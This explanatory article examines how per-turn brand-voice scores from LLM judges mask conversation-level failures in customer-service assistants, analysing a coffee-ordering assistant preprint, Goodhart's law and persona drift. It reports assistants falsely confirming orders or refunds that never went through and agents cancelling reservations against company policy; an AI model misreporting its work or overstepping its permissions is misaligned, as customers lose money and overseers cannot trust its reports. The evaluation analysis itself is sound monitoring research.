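# How narrow custom metrics hide failures in deployed AI assistants

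## What a per-turn brand-voice score measures

Companies with customer-facing AI assistants need a way to check thousands of conversations that no employee will read. They usually use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score the assistant's output against written criteria. Some criteria, such as checks for false statements or harmful content, come with the evaluation software. Teams write others, called custom metrics, for their own products. Brand voice, meaning whether the assistant keeps to the company's style, is a common example in evaluation tools' documentation. Teams often score brand voice for each turn, which is one user message and the assistant's reply, and then average the scores.

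An invented conversation shows what such an average can leave out. A customer tells a kitchenware shop's assistant that her new kettle arrived cracked and that she wants her money back. The assistant apologizes warmly, explains that damaged goods qualify for a full refund, and asks for her order number. She sends it. The assistant thanks her and asks whether she would like the refund on her card or as store credit. She chooses her card. The assistant says that's no problem and that it can start the refund once it has her order number. She sends the number again and asks how long the money will take. The assistant thanks her for her patience and says it will take three to five working days from the date of issue. The conversation ends, and the shop never issues the refund.

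*How to evaluate multi-turn conversations* (Wang, 2026), a tutorial from the evaluation company Braintrust, describes two scores. The first, "brand alignment", grades each reply separately on whether it addresses the issue with concrete next steps, has an empathetic and professional tone, and follows company policy. An A counts as 100%, a B as 50% and a C as 0%, and the software averages the grades. The second score grades the whole conversation only on whether it resolved the customer's issue, with 100% for yes and 0% for no.

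Each reply about the kettle offers a next step in a kind tone and gets the policy right, so each plausibly earns an A. The per-turn average is then 100%, while the whole-conversation score is 0%. Wang says this combination is possible, as is the opposite, where a series of B-grade replies still solves the problem.

No single reply in the exchange is bad, since a good support agent asks for an order number when there isn't one yet. This is a conversation-level failure, one that shows only in the relation between turns or in the outcome. The assistant lost track of its state, the information it must carry from one turn to the next, which here was the order number and an open refund. Braintrust's course module *Analyzing multi-turn traces* uses a nearly identical example, in which the customer gives an order number on turn 1 and the bot asks for it again on turn 4.

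### How a team builds the score

To create a custom metric, a team writes a criterion in a sentence or two and turns it into a prompt for the LLM judge. IBM's *Creating custom evaluations with LLM as a judge* describes three parts: the prompt, a list of permitted grades with a number for each, and a mapping that fills the blanks in the prompt from columns of logged data. IBM's example metric grades answers for completeness, with 1.0 for "complete", 0.5 for "partial" and 0 for "incomplete". Its prompt has two blanks, one for the question and one for the answer.

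The mapping determines what information the judge can use. Databricks' 2024 documentation, *Configure advanced evaluation for agents*, includes a narrow example, a "professional tone" judge whose prompt contains only the assistant's response. Because the prompt leaves out the user's message, the judge could pass a brisk, businesslike reply to someone reporting a death in the family.

Some tools give the judge a window of recent turns instead. The coherence metric in Comet's *Conversation LLM Judges* has an adjustable window size, ten by default. Datadog's *Custom LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluators* lets a team choose whether the judge sees one model call or step, a trace of several steps, or an entire user session in a single prompt.

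Even a full transcript can be too little. Suppose the assistant's last message had announced that the refund had gone through, while the payment system showed nothing. A judge with only the messages to go on would have good reason to answer that the shop had resolved the issue. DeepEval's *Multi-Turn Evaluation*, a guide to an evaluation library, includes a test scenario in which a frustrated customer wants a refund and the expected outcome is "Customer receives refund confirmation and apology". Read literally, a false confirmation would satisfy that. To catch the lie, the judge needs the assistant's calls to the payment system as well, or the payment record itself. (DeepEval's format can carry tool calls, but the developer has to include them.)

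Datadog then accepts the verdict as a true/false answer, a number or a label, and the team decides which results count as a pass. For example, a team using the labels "Excellent", "Good" and "Poor" might count the first two as passes.

The software usually averages many verdicts into one number. Microsoft's *Evaluate with the Azure AI Evaluation SDK*, also from 2024, describes scoring a conversation turn by turn and aggregating the results into one conversation score. By mid-2026, Microsoft's documentation for its Foundry platform listed both turn-level and conversation-level evaluation, with the latter still labeled "preview".

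DeepEval's *Role Adherence* is explicit about the arithmetic for a metric close to brand voice, which checks whether the assistant stays in its assigned persona:

role adherence = assistant turns in role ÷ all assistant turns

The default passing threshold is 0.5, so an assistant passes even if it drops its persona in five replies out of ten.

The last component is the release gate, the automatic pass/fail check that determines whether a new version of the assistant ships. DeepEval's guide recommends running a fixed set of simulated conversations on every change and failing the build when scores drop below the team's thresholds. A team can have a metric for months without using it in a gate.

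### What a real brand-voice definition registers

Snowglobe is a tool that tests chatbots in simulated conversations. Its *Create Custom Metrics* includes a complete and fairly careful brand-voice prompt, which has a judge rate the conversation from 1 to 5. The voice should be friendly but professional, helpful and "solution-oriented", and confident without arrogance, and it should use "we" and "our" for the company. A 5 means the assistant embodies the voice throughout, a 4 means there are one or two minor deviations, and a 1 means complete inconsistency. The prompt also gives examples of good replies, such as "We're happy to help you troubleshoot this issue...", and bad ones, such as "That's not my problem to solve...".

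A judge with this prompt can detect slang, arrogance, brush-offs and a shift from formal to chatty during a conversation. These are real faults, and there is some evidence that judges notice manner of this kind. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Conversations*, a tutorial for another tool, Ragas, runs two tone metrics on two conversations in which a bank customer resets a forgotten PIN. One metric describes Japanese norms of politeness and the other Mexican norms. The formal conversation passed both metrics, and the breezy one passed only the Mexican metric. Two hand-written samples are thin evidence of accuracy, but the customer got a new PIN in both, so the difference in verdicts came from manner rather than outcome.

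The kettle conversation varies the outcome but not the manner, and Snowglobe's prompt gives a judge little basis for scoring the outcome. "Solution-oriented" is the only phrase that a judge model might stretch to cover a missing refund. A team using this metric to find lost refunds therefore depends on how the model interprets that phrase. The five anchors describe only degrees of being on-brand, and the example replies are opening phrases that don't show whether any help followed, so the likely score is a 5.

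A Ragas tutorial includes a "Brand Voice Metric", a yes/no check on whether the assistant's communication is "friendly, approachable, helpful, clear, and concise". Another criterion in the same tutorial passes a conversation only if the assistant completes every request without the user having to ask again. In one example, a customer wants a higher credit limit and an explanation for a declined payment. The chatbot explains the payment, asks whether there is anything else, and gets to the credit limit only when the customer brings it up a second time, so the conversation scores 0 on this criterion. Ragas does not run the brand-voice check on this conversation, but the chatbot is courteous throughout and would probably pass.

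Measurement theorists in education and psychology call this defect construct underrepresentation, meaning that a test covers too little of what it claims to measure. A driving exam that consisted only of a written paper would have it. Whether a metric has the defect depends as much on what people claim it measures as on the metric itself. Snowglobe's prompt looks reasonable as a measure of brand voice, but the score covers too little when a dashboard labels it "quality" or a manager reads it that way, because quality includes whether customers get their money back.

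### Masking and the Goodhart effect

The practical result is masking, in which a good score hides a serious failure because the metric cannot detect it. Masking differs from ordinary judge error. If a judge scoring tone passes a rude reply, it has made a mistake that a better model or a clearer prompt might correct. A judge that gives the kettle conversation full marks for tone has made no mistake, and a better model would give the same marks.

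A metric can also mask failures when nobody has optimized the assistant for it. Suppose the kettle conversation happened on the assistant's first day, and the team wrote the brand-voice metric a week later and ran it over the old logs. The conversation would still score 100%, even though nobody had tuned the assistant toward that score. If a score depends only on manner, two conversations with the same manner get the same score, regardless of what happened to the refund.

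"Goodhart's law" is a misleading label for this, though people often use it. The Goodhart effect is the weakening of a metric's link to quality that comes from optimizing for the metric, so there has to be a link in the first place. For example, suppose that in the shop's early months the conversations that went wrong also tended to turn curt, so a low brand-voice score was a rough sign of a lost refund. The team then rewrites the assistant's instructions every week and keeps whichever version scores best on brand voice. This selection removes the curtness but not the lost refunds, so failed conversations eventually score as high as successful ones and the score no longer helps identify lost refunds.

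The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the remark at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. As Goodhart (2006) repeated it, "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He was talking about monetary policy, and has said he meant the remark as a humorous aside. Authorities had adopted targets for the growth of the money supply because certain measures of money had moved predictably with the wider economy, but those relationships then broke down. Some of that was to be expected in a decade of oil shocks and high inflation, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the authorities had chosen as targets.

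*On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 Reserve Bank of Australia paper, cites a comparison that nearly has a control group. Across a range of developed economies, the money measure each country targeted related to the economy differently from the measures it didn't target. The paper takes this as a sign that private individuals respond differently to a targeted measure. Targeted and untargeted measures in the same country are exposed to the same shocks, so general turbulence is a weak explanation for the difference.

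The popular version came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was drawing on Keith Hoskin, who had used almost the same words in a book chapter the year before.

Both versions describe a change, in which Goodhart's regularity collapses or Strathern's good measure stops being good once it becomes a target. A brand-voice score that was never related to refunds has no such relationship to lose when a team tunes on it. The distinction matters for repairs, since a team that blames Goodhart may stop tuning on the score or rotate its metrics, and neither step would have found the missing refund. A better check is to compare the scores of failed and successful conversations from before any tuning. If there was no gap even then, the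 metric never captured the failure. If there was a gap and it closed as the team tuned, that points to the Goodhart effect.

Optimizing for a per-turn brand-voice score can introduce failures that the score doesn't detect. If a change to the instructions makes every reply warmer but accidentally drops the refund step, the score rises and the change looks like a pure improvement.

### Where the failure gets lost

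The kettle conversation can stop a release only if the unit the judge scores includes enough of the conversation to show the fault, the rubric has a category for that fault, and the gate acts on the score. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, traced missed defects in a coffee-ordering assistant to failures at all three points.

A judge that scores one reply at a time cannot tell that the customer had already sent her order number. DeepEval's role-adherence metric gives the judge the preceding conversation, but the judge still assesses only whether each reply is in character, and a polite second request for an order number is in character. Catching the failure requires changing both the unit scored and the question the judge answers, as in the metrics DeepEval's guide recommends for checking whether the assistant remembered facts and satisfied requests.

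A judge can record a verdict only under the categories named in its rubric. If brand voice is the only category, a judge that reads the whole transcript and detects the missing refund can at most mention it in a comment or lower the tone score for an unrelated fault. More categories help, but their weights can undo much of the benefit. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) scores sales chats from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions, with 10% of the weight on memory of the conversation and 5% on brand consistency. A chat with the lowest mark for memory and full marks for everything else would still score 4.6. Datadog recommends a single goal per evaluator, and there is a good case for narrow criteria, but a team then needs enough of them to cover what can go wrong.

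A score's effect on a release depends on how the team uses it. *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) describes how Dropbox uses metrics for Dash, its workplace search assistant. A missing citation is a hard failure that blocks the change. Missing a numerical limit, such as a response time of at most five seconds for 95% of requests, also blocks deployment. Rubric scores for tone, formatting and narrative quality go to dashboards, where people monitor them over time.

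That order of priorities makes sense for a product whose answers have to rest on the company's own documents. The kitchenware shop could copy the structure and still get it wrong by scoring resolution as one more rubric item. The judge would record "not resolved", the figure on a chart would change, and the release would go ahead. It would be worse to let brand voice block releases while resolution was only charted, because the team would then have a standing reason to tune for brand voice, and the gate could reject a version that issued every refund but sounded a little curt.

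## A coffee-ordering assistant judged on intent, brand voice and personalization

Zhang, Wang and Lei studied an assistant that takes orders by chat, in two languages, for a coffee brand in Singapore. They work at Lumivate, the company that built it, which makes ordering assistants for food and drink companies. They compared the faults that the assistant's automatic checks caught with those that people found by reading the transcripts, and published the comparison in June 2026 as a preprint, before peer review. In one batch of conversations, the reported failure rate was zero, but human review confirmed 23 defects. The zero is easy to misread because the check behind it ignored the judge's scores.

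### The assistant and its automatic checks

An assistant that takes orders has to keep track of more information than one that answers questions, including what is in the cart, which allergies the customer has declared, whether a proposed order is waiting for an answer, and whether it has flagged the conversation for special handling. It acts through tools, which are functions the language model can call to read the cart or place the order, for example. A rule called the "confirm gate" forbids the assistant from placing an order until the customer has explicitly confirmed it. Without this rule, the assistant might charge a customer for a latte they had only asked about.

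Lumivate tested the assistant in a loop of generated conversations, each with five to nine user turns. These conversations are counted in rounds. The loop deliberately favored situations that gave the assistant more state to track, such as complicated dietary needs and cancelled orders.

An LLM judge then scored the assistant under three rubric categories: intent (roughly, whether it dealt with what the customer wanted), brand voice and personalization. The judge could also describe a suspected bug in a free-text field.

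The release gate failed a round only if the assistant stopped responding or broke a hard assertion, a coded condition that is either true or false. A low score in any of the three categories could not fail a round, and neither could a bug note that described the fault in plain words.

### What human review found

The paper compares the automatic checks with human review in batches. In the first batch, reviewers confirmed nine patterns (faults that recurred across rounds), two of which the automatic checks had captured. In the second batch, the gate flagged none of the 100 rounds, while reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects and seven new patterns.

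The samples are small, and the paper gives Wilson intervals, a standard way to put a range around a proportion in such cases. The 95% interval is about 6% to 55% for two out of nine, and 0% to about 14% for zero out of 23. The "one in five" in the paper's title is close to the first batch's 22%, but nine patterns are too few to distinguish a check that catches one fault in five from one that catches half. The paper acknowledges this and says its conclusion rests only on the upper ends of the intervals. Even so, the abstract's "well under a quarter" is stronger than the first batch can support.

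The third batch tested the review process itself. A first pass proposed 147 issues, and an independent verifier tried to refute each one before accepting it. The verifier confirmed 85 (58%, with an interval of about 50% to 66%), refuted 22, and neither confirmed nor refuted the other 40.

This matters for the second batch, whose 23 defects were identified by a single analyst, under a rule that a fault had to occur more than once to count. If the verifier would have confirmed only 58% of them, about 13 would remain, and catching none of those 13 would still put the upper limit on the catch rate at about 23%. So the result doesn't depend on the analyst having been right every time.

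Reviewers confirmed 30 patterns, 15 of which belonged to types the rubric had no category for. The paper groups the missing types under state tracking (what is in the cart, which offer is open), guardrails (rules such as the one on confirmation) and recovery (getting a conversation back on course after an error). It also proposes a separate category for safety. Half falls slightly short of the "most defects" that the abstract places outside the rubric, but a count of patterns gives a rare fault the same weight as a daily one.

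### From a bug note to a brand-voice score

The judge wrote a bug note in 125 of the 220 rounds (57%), but none of the 220 failed the gate. A keyword rule sorted the notes by theme and put 114 under confirmation or cart faults. In 113 of those 114 rounds, the judge had filed its score under brand voice.

Brand voice had become a catch-all for other kinds of failure. A note might describe a customer who confirmed an order twice and never got it, but the only structured record of the problem was a mark under brand voice.

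This differs from the masking in the kettle conversation, where the brand-voice score showed no sign of the missing refund. Lumivate's judge may well have lowered the brand-voice score for some of these faults, but a lower score under that name would be hard to act on. Someone who sees it fall will reasonably look at the assistant's wording, and may rewrite the tone instructions while orders keep disappearing. The score also becomes a worse measure of brand voice, since either slang or an empty cart could lower it.

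The argument is missing the share of trouble-free rounds that also received a brand-voice score, which is needed to show that judges *chose* brand voice as the place to record cart faults. If nearly all of those rounds had one, 113 out of 114 would mostly reflect how the scoring form worked. This reading is plausible because in three conversations analyzed in detail, the judge could only select brand voice or leave the label blank. The practical damage is the same either way, but the remedy may differ. A better form is needed if judges used brand voice because they had no other option, but judges that treat lost orders as a matter of manner may go on doing so after the team adds more categories.

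Research on rubrics suggests that both could happen. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested six judge models on responses that another model had rewritten to exploit the judges' instructions, and it describes two biases that come from rubrics. In "criteria loophole" bias, a judge given a rubric is more likely to overlook whatever the rubric leaves out. In "criteria entanglement" bias, a judge gives similar scores across categories that ought to be independent, as a teacher who likes a pupil's handwriting may also give the argument a higher mark.

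Lumivate's free-text field seems to have limited the first bias, since the judge could write about faults that it had no category for, but the field did not affect the scores. The tests by Li and colleagues used older models and deliberately altered responses, so they show that these biases exist but not how often they occur in an ordinary ordering chat. On the unaltered responses, adding a rubric changed the judges' accuracy by between −0.25 and +3.28 percentage points, so a rubric does not guarantee better judgment even when nobody is trying to exploit it.

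### Two conversations, turn by turn

Two invented conversations show how these faults get past the checks. In the first, a customer opens by saying she is allergic to dairy and asks what she can have. The assistant suggests kopi-o, black coffee with sugar, and promises to remember her allergy. She adds one to her cart on turn 2, then asks about pickup times on turn 3 and chooses ten o'clock. On turn 4 she asks for something richer for the afternoon, and the assistant cheerfully recommends kopi-c, which comes with evaporated milk.

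If a judge scores only the last reply, its input is a request for a richer drink and a friendly answer that supplies one, so intent and brand voice both look fine. Personalization is the most natural metric for catching the forgotten allergy, but only if the judge's input includes turn 1 and its definition of personalization covers avoiding drinks that would make the customer ill. A different judge could credit the assistant for remembering that she likes coffee. The assistant responded promptly, so the gate detects no hang, and the round passes unless somebody has written an assertion about allergies.

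Lumivate did have some coded tests for allergies. *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), a companion preprint about the same assistant, describes a suite of 238 test cases that run on each change to the software. Six of them check the list of blocked allergens, but none of the 238 test memory. The suite could therefore test whether the assistant blocked a drink when the allergy was on record, but not whether the allergy was still on record three turns later.

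In the second, shorter conversation, a customer orders two coffees and a plate of toast. The assistant reads the order back and asks her to confirm. On turn 2 she writes "confirm". The assistant thanks her, lists the items again and asks whether she would like to go ahead. On turn 3 she writes "just confirm my order". The assistant says of course, shows her the cart again and invites her to confirm when she's ready, but it never calls the tool that places the order.

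As with the kettle, no single reply looks wrong, so a judge that saw only the last one would find little wrong. A judge that saw the whole exchange might describe the bug accurately, but it would have to score it under intent, brand voice or personalization. The gate would pass the round whether the judge saw the last reply or the whole exchange.

The real assistant had a very similar failure, which Zhang and colleagues describe in the companion preprint. It had occasionally placed orders that customers had not confirmed, and a batch of fixes to the confirmation rule overcorrected. For a time, an explicit "confirm" produced no order in roughly half of rounds. The live judge's overall signal barely changed, and the team found the problem only through exhaustive human review.

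The paper presents this as an example of what an aggregate score can hide. It is one, but part of it may have a simpler explanation. If the monitored signal was the gate's pass rate, it could not have changed, because an assistant that politely declines to place orders doesn't hang, and there was no assertion for it to break. The missing assertion was that the assistant must place the order if the customer explicitly confirms. It belonged in the routing tests, a part of the test suite that had no cases at the time.

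Such faults also occur outside generated conversations. Stomp's *Customer's order not processed despite being 'confirmed'* (2025), an article on a Singapore news site that takes submissions from readers, reports one on a different company's ordering platform. A customer ordered catering for 110 people, and the platform replied that the order was complete and confirmed for delivery at 8am on September 8. When the customer checked that morning, the reply was "I don't have any saved order". The caterer apologized and said that its AI platform was still in testing. The confirmation message, as Stomp quotes it, was clear, friendly and complete, with the menu split correctly into halal and non-halal portions, so it would have passed a brand-voice evaluation.

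### How much context each defect needs

Zhang, Wang and Lei order the defects by how much of a conversation a reviewer has to see to notice them. They range from turn-local defects, which show in a single turn, to cross-turn defects, where the evidence lies in a relation between turns. The judge did better on turn-local defects and mostly missed cross-turn ones. The table lists the paper's examples, with a note on what it would take to spot each one.

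| Defect | Authors' class | What goes wrong | What a reviewer needs to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong language | Turn-local | The assistant answers in a language that the customer isn't using | The customer's message and the reply |
| Fabricated statistic | Turn-local | The assistant gives a made-up figure | The reply, plus a way to check the figure |
| Cart hallucination | Cross-turn | The assistant claims to have added an item that isn't in the cart | The reply and the cart itself |
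| Stale referent | Cross-turn | "The second one" points to an item on an outdated list | The turns in which each list appeared |
| Escalation lockout | Cross-turn | A flag for special handling never resets | The turn that set the flag and those that follow |
| Confirmation lockout | Cross-turn | The customer confirms and no order goes through | The proposal, the confirmation and the tool calls |

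The classification is useful, but the cross-turn class mixes two kinds of missing evidence: earlier turns, and records of the cart and tool calls. A judge needs the earlier turns to spot a stale referent. To spot a cart hallucination, it may need only the cart as it stands after the current turn. A confirmation lockout can also show within a single turn if the judge has the tool calls, because the customer writes "confirm" and no call to place the order follows. If a team gave its judge the full transcript but not the cart or tool calls, the judge could spot stale referents but would still miss many of the other two failures.

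Two annotators also independently labeled 80 rounds to test whether people can apply the classification consistently. The judge's scores, bug notes and gate results had been removed from the transcripts. One annotator found defects in 15 rounds and the other in nine, with eight in common. They agreed on the class of all eight, labeling seven cross-turn and one turn-local. With only one turn-local case, this agreement is weak evidence of where the line between the classes falls.

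On whether a round had a defect at all, the annotators agreed in 72 of 80 cases, or 90%. Most rounds had no defect, so two people marking at random at the same rates would have agreed 74% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance the annotators achieved:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.74) ÷ (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.61

By the usual conventions this is substantial agreement, although the interval is wide, from 0.33 to 0.83. In seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator found a real defect that the other missed. Careful reviewers also miss defects, so the human reviews in this study probably undercount the assistant's faults.

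### Did the judge see the defects?

The paper's main conclusion is that the judge mostly detected the faults, but the rubric and the gate then discarded its observations. If so, a team in the same position could recover much of the lost information just by connecting components it already has. There is very good evidence that the observations were discarded, but much weaker evidence that the judge mostly detected the faults.

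The gate had no connection to the judge's scores or notes, so it would have flagged 0% of the batch whether the judge was perfect or wrote random words. The authors acknowledge this lack of connection, yet they also use the 0% as evidence of how little an LLM judge catches, and the companion preprint describes it as the judge "flagging 0%" of the batch. The gate's output can't support either claim about the judge. A second figure has a similar weakness. Across two sets of rounds, the authors count 269 in which the assistant responded and the judge left a note, with no gate failures among them. Counting only rounds in which the assistant responded excludes hangs, one of only two things that could have made the gate fail.

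The remaining evidence that the judge saw the defects is the 125 notes, but nobody measured how many of those notes were right. A keyword rule can show only that a note mentions a cart, not that anything was wrong with the cart.

The double annotation allows a rough check of the judge's notes. Together, the two annotators found defects in 16 of 80 rounds (20%), while the judge wrote notes in 57% of its 220 rounds. If the 80 rounds resemble the 220, at most about a third of the notes (20 ÷ 57) could fall on rounds where either annotator saw a defect, even if the judge missed nothing. Allowing for sampling error, the true share of defective rounds might be as high as 30%, in which case nearly half the notes would still have no matching human finding.

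This comparison could be unfair to the judge. Annotators miss defects, as the paper's exercise showed, and the sample may differ from the 220 rounds in ways that matter. If many of the 220 rounds came from the period when the confirmation rule was broken, an accurate judge should note confirmation and cart faults in about 52% of rounds. But the low defect rate in the annotated sample is still hard to square with the paper's statement that the judge makes the right observation "on a majority of defective rounds". The reported figure is for a majority of all rounds. A judge that notes faults in most rounds will probably note them in most defective rounds, even if it is inaccurate.

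If Lumivate had connected the notes to the gate as they stood, so that any note failed the round, more than half of all rounds would have failed. That would have been an overdue warning if the notes were right, but if most of them were false alarms, the team would probably have switched the new check off within days.

It is also unclear how much of the conversation the judge was given. The authors' first explanation for the misses is that the judge scored only the final response of a turn, so it could not detect a fault whose evidence lay three turns back. Yet it wrote 114 notes about confirmation and cart faults, most of which the authors classify as cross-turn. Either the judge had more of the conversation than this explanation implies, or it was inferring faults from a single reply, in which case many of the inferences were probably wrong.

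A judge model that lacks part of the record may miss most errors or object to most steps. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026) had five judge models decide whether a given step was a mistake, first with the record's tool calls missing and then with them restored. In one condition, Claude Opus 5 flagged two of 30 erroneous steps without the calls and 20 of 30 with them. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 22 of the 30 erroneous steps without the calls, but it also flagged 23 of 30 comparison steps. Restoring the calls cut its flags on comparison steps to seven and left its flags on erroneous steps almost unchanged, at 20. A high rate of objections is therefore poor evidence that a judge has the information it needs. Lumivate's judge, which left notes in 57% of rounds, may likewise be flagging too much because it lacks input.

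A different experiment used neither a narrow rubric nor a disconnected gate. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran AI agents on simulated airline and retail customer service and had an LLM judge pass or fail each conversation based on its messages and tool calls. Two people independently labeled 120 of the conversations and confirmed that in 11 of them the agent had changed the database against company policy, for example by cancelling a reservation that did not qualify for cancellation. The judge passed all 11 when given shortened transcripts and 10 when given full ones.

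Here, no category prevented the judge from failing any of these conversations. The human labelers also marked 53 of the 120 conversations as wrong on the broader question of whether the agent should have changed anything, which includes changes it should have made but didn't. Four versions of the judge each caught between six and nine of the 53. A stronger model did better on the 11 forbidden changes but still passed six of them. With the policy document in its prompt, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations.

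The result came from different agents and a different judge, so it doesn't show that Lumivate's judge failed to detect the lost orders. But other teams can't safely assume that their judge will detect lost orders and that the rubric only lacks a criterion for them. A team should measure this on its own conversations before it spends a month redesigning the rubric.

### Other problems with the counts

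The two catches in the first batch are difficult to explain, because a gate that responds only to hangs and hard assertions should have missed most of the nine patterns. According to the paper, the judge's catches in that batch were counted from an automatically recorded ledger of faults, while the second batch was measured on the judge's actual flags. It is not clear how an entry got into the ledger. If the ledger drew on the judge's notes, then the 22% is evidence about the judge's performance. If it drew on gate failures, those two patterns presumably involved hangs or broken assertions, and the 22% measures the gate instead.

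The first batch's round numbers also fall within the second batch's range. If the shared numbers refer to the same rounds, the two results don't independently confirm each other. The automatic checks would also have caught two patterns in a set of rounds where the gate flagged nothing, which only makes sense if the two batches counted catches differently. Averaging the two results or treating them as a trend could therefore be misleading.

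The paper gives two opposing arguments about errors in the human labels. It says in one place that noisier human review could only narrow the measured gap between people and the judge, and in another that labeling noise could only widen it. Both effects are possible. The true gap is wider than measured if reviewers miss defects that the judge also missed, and narrower if they report defects that aren't there. False reports do happen, since 22 of the 147 candidates in the third batch were refuted. The paper describes a plan to have someone annotate the second batch again. The companion preprint cites the same batch, so any correction would affect both papers.

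The choice of conversations also favors large gaps. The loop generated many rounds about allergies and cancellations because those make it hard for an assistant to keep track of the conversation. The paper acknowledges that real customers would produce a larger share of faults confined to a single turn, which the checks are better at catching. A customer who orders one drink gives the assistant little to track. The exact shares should not be applied to live traffic or used to correct another company's reported failure rate. The finding about the gate is more likely to hold in live traffic, because the gate never uses the scores, whatever customers say.

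The authors studied their own employer's product. They tested only one coffee brand's assistant, using whichever judge model was in use at the time. Companies don't usually advertise that their assistant loses orders, which is a reason to believe the defects were real. But Lumivate also built the test suite that the companion preprint presents as a way to catch such regressions, and a negative account of LLM judges strengthens the case for that suite. The authors say they have kept the raw scores, notes and analysis script in the project's repository. Since the script computes the figures of 125, 113 and zero directly from logged fields, an outsider with access could check them without relying on anyone's reading of a transcript.

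### The experiment the authors proposed

Zhang, Wang and Lei describe, but did not run, an experiment to separate the possible causes. They would add the four missing categories (state tracking, guardrails, recovery and safety) to the rubric, have the judge rescore a human-labeled batch, and measure how much of the gap closes. They would then compare this with a judge that assesses the whole course of the conversation and can see cart changes, the open proposal and the declared allergies.

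The paper predicts that the new categories alone would get guardrail failures labeled correctly but would recover few of the missed cross-turn faults, which it says need the larger unit. This prediction is hard to reconcile with the paper's diagnosis. If the judge already detects most of these faults and lacks only a category and a connection to the gate, supplying both should recover most of them. Recovering only a few would mean that the judge misses many of them and that detection is a bigger part of the problem than the paper's summary suggests. Both claims could hold if the judge detects confirmation and cart faults, which dominate its notes, but misses stale referents and forgotten allergies. That may be true, but confirming it would take recall figures for each type of defect.

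A smaller test could come first, and it might need no new labeling. The two annotators worked without seeing the judge's notes, so their labels for the 80 rounds are a fair reference for checking those notes. Comparing them would give the notes' recall (the share of defective rounds where the judge wrote one) and specificity (the share of clean rounds where it wrote nothing). The recall estimate would be rough, with only 16 defective rounds. The 64 rounds in which neither annotator found a defect would better show how often the judge raises a false alarm, which a team would want to know before letting a bug note block a release. The paper estimates that a properly calibrated figure would take about 200 labeled turns.

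## Brand voice over a long conversation

A brand-voice score can miss failures of style, which it is meant to catch, as well as failures of substance like the kettle refund and the lost coffee orders. An assistant's tone can change over a conversation while its average score stays high, and a judge asked to rate style may be partly rating something else, such as whether the answer is correct.

### How far assistants drift

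Researchers use the term "persona drift" for the gradual loss of an assigned character or tone. A company usually sets its assistant's voice in a system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before the customer's first message. That prompt stays the same while the conversation after it grows.

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave each of two copies of a chatbot its own instruction, such as "Always reply in French," and had them talk to each other for eight turns. They went back to each turn, replaced the simulated user's message with a fixed test question, and had the chatbot answer again. A short program scored each answer from 0 to 1, for example by estimating the probability that the text was French. The question was always the same, so any trend in the scores had to come from the preceding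 conversation.

In 200 such conversations, Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own instruction less and less and gradually began to follow the other chatbot's. GPT-3.5 drifted too. In a smaller Llama model, the share of attention (the weight the model gives to each earlier piece of text) going to the system prompt fell sharply from one turn to the next. The researchers treat this as a possible cause of the drift, since the measurement shows only that the two declines occur together.

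Those models are now obsolete, and few customers talk like a chatbot with its own instructions. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) used scripted user messages to test seven newer models. Six were open models with 4 to 49 billion parameters, and the seventh was Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played eight fictional characters in dialogues of more than 100 turns. In some dialogues, the user interviewed the character about itself. In others, the user made requests that real people had sent to chatbots, such as for a shortbread recipe or a four-day itinerary for Lyon.

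An LLM judge rated every reply from 1 to 5 on style, the character's knowledge, and staying in character. All three ratings fell as the dialogues went on, and they fell further when the user was making requests. Requests are the more relevant case for a shop, since its customers rarely ask the assistant about itself.

The models moved back toward the way they write without a persona rather than becoming erratic. By the end of the dialogues, an automatic search found 41% fewer word patterns that distinguished persona replies from ordinary ones (95% interval: 36.5% to 45.7%). This is a large loss, but more than half of the patterns remained after a conversation longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

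A typical support chat should lose less than that. Larger models drifted less, though even the largest ones tested drifted. The starting voice probably matters too. Most assistants write in a roughly "friendly but professional" voice by default, so a brand with that voice might not notice a return to the default, whereas a dry, deadpan voice would change more.

The topic of a conversation may also affect how well an assistant keeps its voice. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks the internal activity of three open models during long conversations, along a direction associated with their default assistant persona. The models often moved away from that default in conversations about therapy or philosophy but stayed fairly close to it in conversations about coding. An assistant that mostly tracks parcels may therefore keep its voice better than one that mostly consoles people, but this is a guess,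 because the conversations in the study were rather different.

### The same average for two different conversations

Suppose a judge scores an assistant's brand voice from 1 to 5 after each reply, and a reply passes if it scores at least 3. Two customers each spend ten turns choosing a wedding present.

| Conversation | Scores for replies 1 to 10 | Average | Last minus first | Slope per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
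| Drifting | 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 | 4.0 | −2 | −0.25 |
| Uneven | 4, 3, 5, 4, 5, 3, 4, 5, 3, 4 | 4.0 | 0 | −0.01 |

Every reply passes in both conversations, and the averages are identical because an average ignores order. The slope is that of the straight line that best fits the scores:

slope = Σ(t − mean t)(score at t − mean score) ÷ Σ(t − mean t)²

where t is the turn number. For the drifting conversation this is −21 ÷ 82.5, or about a quarter of a point lost per turn. If that continued, replies would start to fail within a few more turns. The per-turn scores already contain this information, so a team that stores them can recover it without running the judge again.

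*Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025) applied this kind of analysis to ratings from 38 people, who compared a scripted reply with one from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model at each of 23 turns in a negotiation exercise. On overall quality, also scored from 1 to 5, the model's replies lost 0.029 points per turn relative to the scripted ones, or about 0.64 points between the first turn and the last.

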